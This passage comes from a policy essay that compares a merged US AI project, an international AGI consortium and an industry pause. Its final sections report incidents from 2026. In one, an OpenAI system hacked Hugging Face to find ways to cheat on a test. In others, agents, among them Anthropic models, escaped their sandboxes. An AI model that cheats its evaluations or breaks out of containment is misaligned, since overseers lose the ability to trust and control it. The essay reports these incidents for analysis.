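| Same merger, China becomes 25% faster | 19.2 | 25.6 | 6.4 |
| No merger, export controls make China 10% slower | 24 | 35.6 | 11.6 |

If both countries speed up by the same percentage, the lead gets shorter, because both cover the same distance in less time. In this example, the merger lengthens the lead only if China speeds up by less than about 18 percent. Even a project that used its entire lead for safety would have to go ahead when China caught up. If China speeds up by 25 percent, it catches up before month 26 instead of in month 32, so everyone has less time to prepare.

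China may not be able to respond that strongly. Even if all of China's developers merged, they would have less compute than OpenAI alone, by Epoch AI's estimates. But dozens of Chinese companies now duplicate each other's work, so China might gain more than the United States from pooling its researchers. It could also steal or copy much of what it needs.

A longer lead also helps only if someone is willing to use it to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson warn that if the government created the project to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment may be politically harder than it would have been without a merger. An official who proposed a six-month delay would be asking to give up part of the lead the public had paid for.

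### Why racing might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the main assumptions behind a race, that whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive strategic advantage and that governments know this. On these assumptions, China should see an American project as a threat to its survival and consider attacking the data centers before the project succeeds.

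They see three ways to avoid this danger, and each undermines the case for the project. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States has little reason to race against it. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely because it needs enormous data centers and a great deal of electricity. Or China might hold off because it thinks it can win, but then the race is close and the United States has no comfortable lead that would give it time for safety work. Good security creates a similar problem, because China has more reason to attack if it can't steal the weights. With weaker security, China could steal them and keep up, as the Soviet Union did partly by spying on the Manhattan Project.

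In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure that China would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over research that looks harmless. But Rendall et al. think an attack would be much more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. The risk of war may therefore be low when the project begins and highest when it is close to succeeding.

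A simple game helps explain why people disagree about racing. Each country either races or holds back, and the table shows one country's payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

| Whose payoffs | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races | Hold back if the chance that the rival will is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
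| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Above 11% |

The last column follows from the others. If the rival holds back with probability p, then under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is more than 1/9. If these payoffs are right, an agreement could work even if each side had only a rough idea of what the other was doing.

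Their result depends on how they value winning alone. They give it only 2 out of 10 because the winner might start a war, lose control of its AI or become a dictatorship. If winning alone were worth more than mutual restraint, racing would be the better choice at every value of p. A country's leaders and citizens may also value winning alone differently, since a president who expects to control the winning AI has less to fear from a domestic concentration of power.

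Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff for winning alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. A country with much better AI could perhaps overpower one with today's models, but a rival only slightly behind might still be able to defend itself. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with their payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race.

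Their case therefore also depends on their claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that China holds back if the United States does, but only a 20 percent chance if the United States races. With their payoffs, holding back is then worth 2.1 and racing 1.4. If American restraint raised the chance only from 20 to 40 percent, racing would still be slightly better, at 1.4 against 1.2. So the argument works only if China's decision depends strongly on what the United States does.

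Some evidence suggests that China has not already decided to race. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces claims that China is racing to superintelligence almost entirely to American sources. The House Homeland Security Committee describes China's release of open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them. China could compete for customers and influence in this way without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. But a secret program would leave few public traces, and China could still start one later.

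### The case for holding the lead

Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, reported in June that members of both parties support keeping ahead of China. Their best reply to critics is that American restraint does little good if China goes ahead anyway. Katzke and Futerman give a supporting example. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build one. To change its mind, someone would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10 percent, for example with an agreement that each side can verify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless.

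Aschenbrenner hopes that a large lead would let the United States solve the safety problems and then negotiate worldwide rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues respond that the plan works only if China lets the United States win, and then either accepts American terms or can be defeated without unacceptable losses. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to improve safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. They suggest sharing safety research with China even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to have an accident.

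The argument for holding the lead is stronger than the argument for a merger. In the invented example, export controls that slowed China by 10 percent lengthened the lead almost as much as a merger that China did not respond to, and they also delayed China's arrival. China might retaliate against tighter controls too, but the controls would not give anyone in the United States more power over AI developers. Yet the United States has been loosening its controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If the government won't accept the commercial cost of export controls, it may not have a strong case for taking on the political danger of a merger.

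### A tentative verdict against

Hadshar and Davidson are very unsure whether centralizing AI development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad, because it would greatly concentrate power and do little to reduce the risk of AI takeover. They expect China to speed up in response, and they think regulation could control most of the harm from racing among Western companies.

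They could be wrong about either point. Good regulation is difficult, and China may lack the compute to respond. Perhaps only a single project could be secure enough, or someone might design one that reliably shared its models and resisted a coup. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many people do, and accept that someone with a higher estimate could reasonably weigh the risks differently.

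The quality of the projects arguably matters more than their number. An accountable project that shares its models would be better than several companies under bad regulation, and several well-regulated companies would be better than an unchecked monopoly. Both of the better options need a competent government. Someone who supports merging five companies into one project because Washington can't regulate them has to explain why Washington would run the project any better.

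Aschenbrenner would reply that the choice is not really available, because some government project is inevitable and an early, orderly merger is better than a late, chaotic one. Hadshar and Davidson agree that if centralization is coming, it is better to prepare a good version early. But they don't think it is inevitable:

- **Rising costs** favor fewer developers, but not necessarily one. If building AGI cost $50 billion and the market were worth $120 billion, two companies could split the market and both make a profit.
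- **A runaway leader** is a real danger, but the government could require it to sell cheap access to nearly its best models. It could also make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute.
- **National security** will probably draw the government in, but it can work through contracts and partnerships, as it does with weapons manufacturers.

### How much control Washington already has

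Events in 2026 support the last of these points. In June, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued that the result was a licensing system in practice. The president's Super Intelligence Force followed that month.

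The government therefore took two of the most advanced models off the market for 19 days without owning any companies, merging them, or passing a new law. This weakens the argument that only a national project can put elected officials in charge. It also suggests that the government could delay a dangerous release from one company while the others continued to operate.

However, these measures mostly affect who can use a finished model. They don't stop companies from racing to train the next one, or from using it internally before anyone outside knows what it can do. So they have increased the executive branch's power over AI without reducing the pressure to hurry, which is the main benefit of a merger. Officials could change that by requiring approval before a large training run as well as before a release.

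In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not explain how the framework works. This secrecy is a bad sign for both regulation and a merger. If outsiders can't see the criteria, they can't tell whether a president is holding back a model because it is dangerous or because the company has been uncooperative. A merger would also remove the companies that might object in public.

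### Signs that a national project is failing

If a national project is not reducing the risk of takeover, its safety tests will probably never delay anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that testing is of little use to a developer that can't stop. OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 with competitors close behind. A project with a longer lead and no domestic rivals should find pausing easier, so if it never pauses, or if its leaders answer every worrying result by mentioning China, the merger has not gained any useful time. Other warning signs would be a falling share of compute for safety research and AI-written safety reports that no person checks.

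The best indicator of growing political danger may be how far the AI that the project uses is ahead of the AI available to courts, legislators and journalists. A lead of a few months might be a reasonable precaution. If it grows to years, the project's critics will have no way to keep up. Other signs would include acting officials in posts that require Senate confirmation, a supposedly temporary halt to outside sales that continues indefinitely, and unrecorded instructions from senior officials to the AI.

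In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited three conditions as evidence that there was no race with China: governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers moved freely between labs and countries, and many of the best models had open weights. Changes in these conditions are the signs to watch for. If China merged its developers, stopped publishing weights and restricted researchers' travel soon after an American merger, the American project would have provoked the response most likely to cancel its lead. Military pressure on Taiwan would be a more urgent warning.

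Theft is hard to detect from outside. One clue would be if Chinese models suddenly improved and resembled a model the American project had never released, since nobody could have copied that model through paid access.

Outsiders would see few of the other signs unless the project had to report them. Congress could require the project to report regular figures on delayed training runs, access gaps and exemptions from the rules, and give an independent inspector the power to check them. These requirements would have to be in the law that creates the project, because a project that later controlled the country's most capable AI might be able to refuse them.

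## Judging a single international project

Under a single national project, one government would control the most capable AI and be restrained only by its own laws. An international project would divide that control among several governments. Supporters hope this would keep the benefits of having one developer, mainly more time for safety work, while letting other countries stop any one leader from using the project to seize power. Its success would depend largely on what those countries could do if the government hosting the computers broke the agreement.

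### Earlier models

An early attempt to put atomic energy under international control failed within a year. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production and license the rest. No country could have used its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Any AI project that asks China to stop first, in return for promises about what the leading country will do later, faces the same problem.

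CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954, is a popular model for an international AI project. Each member state has one vote, the laboratory publishes its results and does no military work, and anyone may build a rival accelerator. A laboratory like this could do useful safety research, but it would add a developer without removing any. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a closed alternative called MAGIC, a secure multinational consortium that would be the only institution allowed to build advanced AI.

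Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, and Rose Hadshar prefer a less familiar precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat built the first global communications satellite network. The United States could have built the network alone, but it chose to work with partners. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it didn't want the telephone company AT&T to set up a monopoly that served only rich countries. Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962, the United States and its allies signed an interim agreement two years later, and the satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

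Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States started with 60.1 percent, and under the original rules its share could not fall below 50.5 percent. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 points beyond the American share, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. That was the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent.

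| Model | Who owns it | Who votes | Who may build outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 atomic plan | An international authority | UN members, with no veto over punishments | Nobody without a license |
| CERN | Member states | Member states, one vote each | Anyone |
| MAGIC | Member states | Member states | Nobody |
| Intelsat, 1964 | Members, through a shared investment | Members, weighted by use | Members could not join rival global systems, but militaries had their own |
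| MacAskill's AGI project | Governments and companies that buy equity | Governments, weighted by equity | Nobody above a compute limit without approval |

Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes share a technology it could have kept to itself. Intelsat is much weaker evidence that voting rules can restrain a government determined to break them, because no member could have used telephone satellites to overpower the others. Militaries also built separate systems, and US arms export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. A separate American military system would defeat much of the purpose of a joint AGI project.

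### MacAskill's design

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) sets out a detailed design, including a draft treaty. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI" and expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan could join later. MacAskill hopes that leaving it out at the founding would make China more willing to take part.

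The United States would own 52 percent of the project and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. Half of that would be split equally among countries and half by population. Other governments and large companies could buy the last 23 percent in stages, but companies would get no votes.

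Members would ban any training run above 10^27 FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations) unless the project approved it and could check that the model would not be able to automate much AI research. This limit would need regular updating. If better methods made training three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run just under the limit would match one that had originally needed nine times as much compute.

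The project would hire one or more existing companies to build its AI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project pause and resume development, since a pause of even a few months could be very valuable once AI is doing the research.

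Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide the key among the founders, so that six would have to agree before anyone could use it. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

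### Counting the votes

Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could make them alone, and it could block any decision. Simple-majority decisions apparently include raising the compute limit, since the draft treaty leaves that to the project and doesn't list it as a major decision.

Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what values and loyalties it may have, need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points, and the other eight founders have 15 in total. At first it would need nearly all of them, and losing even one with an average share would leave it short. If other governments later bought the remaining 23 percent, the United States could reach 75 percent with their votes, without the support of any other founder.

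To prevent this, MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires approval from two-thirds of the founders. The United States would then always need the support of five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block it. The draft treaty leaves this rule out.

The treaty is also unclear about nonvoting shares. Suppose companies bought the entire 23 percent and only voting shares counted toward the total. If the 10 percent for countries in good standing carried no votes either, the United States would have 52 of 67 points, or 78 percent, and could make every major decision alone. If that 10 percent did carry votes, the United States would have 52 of 77, or 67.5 percent, which is still just over two-thirds. Negotiators could easily fix this by restoring the founders' rule, but a detail like this could give one member full control of a project that looks jointly governed.

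Enforcement is harder to fix. The draft makes enforcing the agreement a major decision, and the other members have at most 48 percent of the votes, so they could never pass a vote to punish the United States.

### If the host breaks the rules

MacAskill argues that a coalition is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because members fear one another and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. If each of the other eight leaders had an independent 10 percent chance of going along with an American power grab, the chance that five or more would do so would be less than 0.1 percent. Nearly all of the danger would therefore come from a president who acted without seeking their agreement.

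If the other founders refused to approve a new model and the president ordered the American data centers to run it anyway, the kill switches would be the fastest remedy. How well they work depends on how many leaders must agree to use them. If all nine must agree, the president can refuse. If any one leader can shut everything down, the switches are a strong but unstable check. With a 1 percent chance per leader per year of a mistaken or malicious shutdown, the project would face about a 9 percent chance of one every year. Requiring six of nine would avoid both problems as long as the switches still worked, but American soldiers could disconnect them from the half of the computers on American soil.

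MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept shared kill switches. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The other founders could then deny a rogue U.S. president half of the project's computers, but the president would keep the half in the United States and could also seize commercial data centers there. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. The AI Futures Project wants countries to be able to destroy one another's compute without merging their developers. In its *AI 2040*, dozens of companies catch up with the frontier and all AI research is public.

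Dividing the encryption key is more secure in theory. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which could, for example, divide the number 7 among three people so that any two of them can recover it. A line starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step, and the three people are given its heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can use their heights to work out the line and where it starts. One person alone learns nothing about the starting point, because a line from any starting point could pass through a single height. A six-of-nine scheme replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine, so five founders acting together would learn nothing about the key.

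But a computer has to decrypt the weights, at least inside its chips, to run the model. Once six founders had approved any use of the model, a host that could copy the weights from the running machines would no longer need their permission. The scheme protects stored weights well, but protecting a running model would also require hardware that the host can't tamper with.

The other members could still cut off supplies. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan, South Korea and Germany supply other essential parts. This gives American allies much more bargaining power than they had over satellites. But an embargo would only stop new chips, and a president who already had enough chips to run superintelligence might not need more. Allies therefore have the most influence before the project builds its data centers, when they are still negotiating the rules.

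I think the checks would probably work against a slow or half-hearted violation, since they would expose it and bring serious consequences for the violator. They would be much less reliable against a president who planned the violation in advance and believed that winning would make the consequences irrelevant.

### The first AGI project as a world government

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar give a more ambitious reason for sharing control. They argue that whoever first builds AGI might end up governing the world without intending to. If alignment works, somebody has to decide what the AI should value and whom it should obey when its instructions are unclear. The obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control a system that could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other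 militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. The board would give power away only if it chose to.

How likely a project is to end up ruling the world depends on how fast and for how long AI improves itself, and whether it can do so inside one project without outside suppliers. A company is the least likely to, because its own government can take it over. A national project has no government above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment. A coalition would be even harder to restrain, since it would have more military power, fewer opponents and perhaps the entire chip supply chain. So although sharing control makes it less likely that one person ends up ruling the world, it may make it more likely that the project does.

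One proposal is that governments should run the project from the start if it might become a government itself, because corporate boards were never designed to control political power. Several governments would be better than one because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Each country's share of the votes would also be fixed in advance, because otherwise a country could create millions of digital citizens and vote itself into power.

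Their preference for democracies over a worldwide vote is more contentious. They point out that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone on Earth increases it only about tenfold. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project. This is a reasonable argument against giving dictators a vote, but it is little comfort to the roughly nine in ten people who live outside the founding countries. MacAskill admits this is unjust but defends it as possibly the most the United States would accept.

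The time limit follows from the same argument. Nobody knows how to design a government for a world with superintelligence, so it seems wise to decide later, with AI's help. Intelsat's interim agreement did give way to a fairer one, because all parties expected America's technological lead to shrink and so each side gained something by waiting. That may not be true of AGI. If AGI makes the host stronger every month, the host will have less reason to compromise when the deadline comes. The draft treaty has no provision for what happens if members fail to agree.

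The deadline also depends on when AGI officially arrives. MacAskill's definition requires AI that can do essentially all useful work more cheaply than people, with an expert committee deciding in doubtful cases. AI might take over AI research well before it meets that standard, so the project could have superintelligence before the five years began. Governments can also manipulate definitions. In September 2026 a US executive order defined "Super Intelligence" to mean everything already called AI. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot* that the term then can't mark a threshold for stricter checks.

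MacAskill and Hadshar say these features become more desirable if one takes the world government scenario seriously, not that they are best overall. MacAskill has also become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the design. He now thinks it more likely that the gains from AI improving its own software will be fairly modest, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would weaken the case for putting all development in one place.

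### Would it end the race with China?

An international project without China would end racing among its members but not the race with China, which most worries American officials. Beijing might even see it as more threatening than a purely American project, since China would face nine governments instead of one. MacAskill proposes rewarding China for staying out of the race. If China stopped training frontier models, it would get access to some of the project's AI, a share of the profits, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty.

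The profits offered to China are small. China has about 17 percent of the world's population and would receive about 0.9 percent of the total profits, out of the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing. It could buy a larger share by joining as a non-founding member, and members could also buy advanced chips, which may be worth more to China than the dividends. But even if China bought all of the remaining 23 percent, the United States and the other founders would have 67 percent of the votes and could pass every major decision without it.

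So China would have to rely mainly on the promise about its sovereignty, which the other founders would have trouble enforcing against the United States. I doubt China would accept unless it expected to lose the race anyway or had its own way of disabling the project.

Allies could do more to slow China than to speed up the project. According to Epoch AI, countries other than the United States and China have together received only a quarter as much AI computing power as the United States since 2022, so that is about the most they could add. Coordinated limits on selling chip-making machines to China might lengthen the project's lead more than the extra computing power would.

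### Slower or less competent?

MacAskill lists bureaucracy among the main disadvantages of an international project, because slow or incompetent decisions could let competitors catch up or even lead to an AI takeover. Including more countries would also give more people access to secrets. His solution is to give other countries a say on only a few questions and let the United States make the day-to-day decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) calls this the core idea.

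Intelsat suggests that this can work. It had one manager, COMSAT, a private company set up by the US government, and it met its main goal within seven years of the law that started it. But although decisions are faster when the United States makes them alone, the other countries provide no check on them. One example is the decision to use a model inside the project. The draft requires a two-thirds vote on "when to deploy a model" but doesn't say whether that covers using the model for the project's own research. If it doesn't, the most dangerous period could pass without a vote, but if it does, researchers might wait weeks for nine governments to approve each new model while China catches up.

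### How reliable does shared control need to be?

The earlier invented example can show how much depends on whether shared control works. In it, several competing projects had a 12 percent risk of takeover and a 5 percent risk of tyranny, while a single national project had an 8 percent risk of takeover and a 12 percent risk of tyranny. Suppose that slower decisions and weaker security give an international project a 9 percent risk of takeover, and that its risk of tyranny is 7 percent if shared control works and 12 percent, the same as for a national project, if it doesn't.

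| Chance that shared control holds | Risk of tyranny | Beats several projects if takeover is worse than tyranny by more than | Beats a national project if takeover is worse than tyranny by less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7% | 0.67 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 9.5% | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 35% | 10.25% | 1.75 times | 1.75 times |
| 0% | 12% | 2.3 times | Never |

With these numbers, the international project is the best of the three for a wide range of values if shared control is certain to hold. If the chance of it holding is below 35 percent, the international project is never the best. Anyone who cares enough about takeover to give up competition would then do better with the national project, which is slightly safer. But if an international project could be as safe as a national one, even a small chance of its checks working would make it the better of the two.

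This may explain why Forethought's researchers can reject a single Western project and still be interested in an international one. Hadshar and Davidson object to a merger mainly because it concentrates power, which is the problem MacAskill's design is meant to solve. If it doesn't, their objection applies to his project too.

### What governments have done so far

No government appears to have proposed a joint AGI project with the United States. The closest thing is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on December 2, 2026. According to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the laboratory will combine public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes it as a nonprofit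 with €800 million in private pledges over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

Anthropic was spending more than $100 million a day on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so €800 million would have covered about eight days of that spending. EFAI will also have public computers, but it is far too small to replace the American developers and doesn't try to stop anyone else from building AI, so it resembles CERN more than Intelsat.

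EFAI also seems to be running late. *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in January that France, Germany and the Commission would launch a "European Frontier AI initiative" in late March. *Frontier AI initiative*, from the European think tank CFG, called that plan the world's best-funded nonprofit AI effort. If EFAI is the same project under a new name, as seems likely, its launch slipped by about eight months. Germany also started its own €125 million program for frontier labs in Europe in May, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026).

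These governments mainly want to depend less on the two leading countries. At the Paris summit where EFAI began, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match either country on its own, but that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by working together.

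Wider diplomacy has produced mostly statements rather than institutions. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for coordination and a slower pace. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), made on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, welcomed this but said practical solutions were urgently needed. In November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirmed a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe and widely available.

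In MacAskill's plan, other democracies first form a coalition and then bargain with Washington, so European cooperation could be a first step. The coalition could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. It could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or to build a competitor, which he calls an "Airbus for AGI" after the European aircraft maker that broke Boeing's dominance. He thinks such threats will be believable only if leaders expect AI to start improving itself very quickly, and that American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet. An agreement might therefore be possible only shortly before AGI, which would leave little time to design the checks.

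### Signs that joint control has become nominal

A host that never changed a proposal because other members objected would suggest that those members had little influence, as would a steady movement of questions from the list of major decisions to the list of ordinary ones. Frequent unanimous votes would be weaker evidence, since Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously even when they had real influence. A new exemption for "internal" or "emergency" use of models would be especially worrying.

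Members should also consider whether they could still use their physical checks. If nobody has tested a kill switch in the past year, or the host keeps postponing the test, they should assume it doesn't work. They should assume the same of the divided key if a complete decrypted copy of the weights stays in one country for convenience, or if the non-American half of the computers keeps arriving late.

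Foreign governments need their own experts inside the project to notice most of this. Bello complains that Canada and Europe can't see the most capable American models, which companies often don't release. Allied governments would have the same problem with a joint project if their officials received only summaries written by the host. Security rules that gradually exclude foreign staff would have the same effect, even if each exclusion had a good reason.

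The clearest warning sign would be a separate military program in the host country that is exempt from the ban on outside training, because the country's leaders could then ignore the joint project whenever they disagreed with it. Members should also be alarmed if the host tries to delay talks on a permanent agreement, or disputes that the project has built AGI when most outside experts think it has.

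## Judging a pause or a ban on more capable systems

A single project, national or international, would keep building more capable AI. The alternative is for everyone to stop, at least for a while, so that safety research can catch up. This would not require giving one organization control of the most advanced AI development, but someone would have to define what counts as stopping, check that everyone had stopped, and decide when work could start again.

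One company can pause alone, several companies can agree to pause, or governments can impose and enforce a halt. The wider the pause, the longer outsiders take to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for anyone else to catch up.

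| Who stops | Time before an outsider catches up | Who decides to restart |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Probably weeks or months | Its own executives |
| All American companies | About six months | The companies, or a government that oversees their agreement |
| The United States and China | Perhaps two years | Both governments |
| Every country | As long as enforcement works | Whoever runs the enforcement |

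A pause long enough to solve hard safety problems must be enforced almost everywhere, which requires someone with the power to coerce. A pause meant to prevent AI takeover could therefore increase the risk of tyranny.

### What companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI paused alone twice. In July it disclosed that one of its AI systems had hacked into the AI startup Hugging Face while looking for information it could use to cheat on a test. On August 18, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. The pause was only partial. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) said it covered "some" training, and Axios reported a two-week stop to some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

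The second pause covered more than the first. On September 20, an agent built to look up information found a gap in the filtering of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and reached a public chatbot. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and stopped running them with tools, but ChatGPT and its other public products stayed available. The company abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more safety measures. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

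Together the two pauses lasted less than four weeks. They show that a leading company can stop and fix a specific fault, but they are little evidence of whether a company would wait a year for an answer to a general problem such as scheming. The pauses may also have cost less than they appear to, because chips that aren't training a model can often serve customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

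Anthropic also stopped some work because of its own accidents. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had escaped a badly configured sandbox. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the settings of some reinforcement learning environments and paused nonessential training. Neither Meta nor Anthropic made its pause depend on the other's, and both released new models before the end of November.

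### The call for a slowdown

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He didn't ask them to stop. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) quotes his hope that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three parts:

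- Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, including desks, badges and laptops.
- The US government might waive antitrust law so that American companies could agree on safety standards.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies didn't speed up while American ones slowed down.

Anthropic said it would do the first part regardless of its rivals, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Altman had also told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, though Siddiqui notes that the labs might find it difficult to agree.

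The main value of evaluators who work inside AI companies may be to make a slowdown believable, though their presence alone doesn't slow anything down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can stop safely if each quickly sees that the other has stopped. OpenAI announced its September pause five days after the incident, and outsiders had to take its word for what had stopped. An evaluator inside the company could have confirmed it the same day, if the company had allowed evaluators to tell its rivals.

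The other two parts need governments. Companies that agree among themselves how fast to improve their products look like a cartel, so they would need the waiver. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but doesn't want the AI industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. If everyone slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. That is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the pace, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

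The US government showed little interest in slowing AI development. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that President Trump had agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes." In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Amodei still assumes that developers can reduce the risk by building AI carefully. People who doubt that anyone yet knows how to build superintelligence safely want governments to prohibit it instead.

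### The Off Switch and a draft treaty

Barnett and Scher, whose four-scenario comparison favored a coordinated halt, ask governments to build the means to stop AI development, which they call an Off Switch, rather than to stop it immediately. The Off Switch would consist of the legal powers, institutions and technical tools needed to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world and keep them shut down for decades. Governments could use it against a single runaway system, for example, or against all large training runs.

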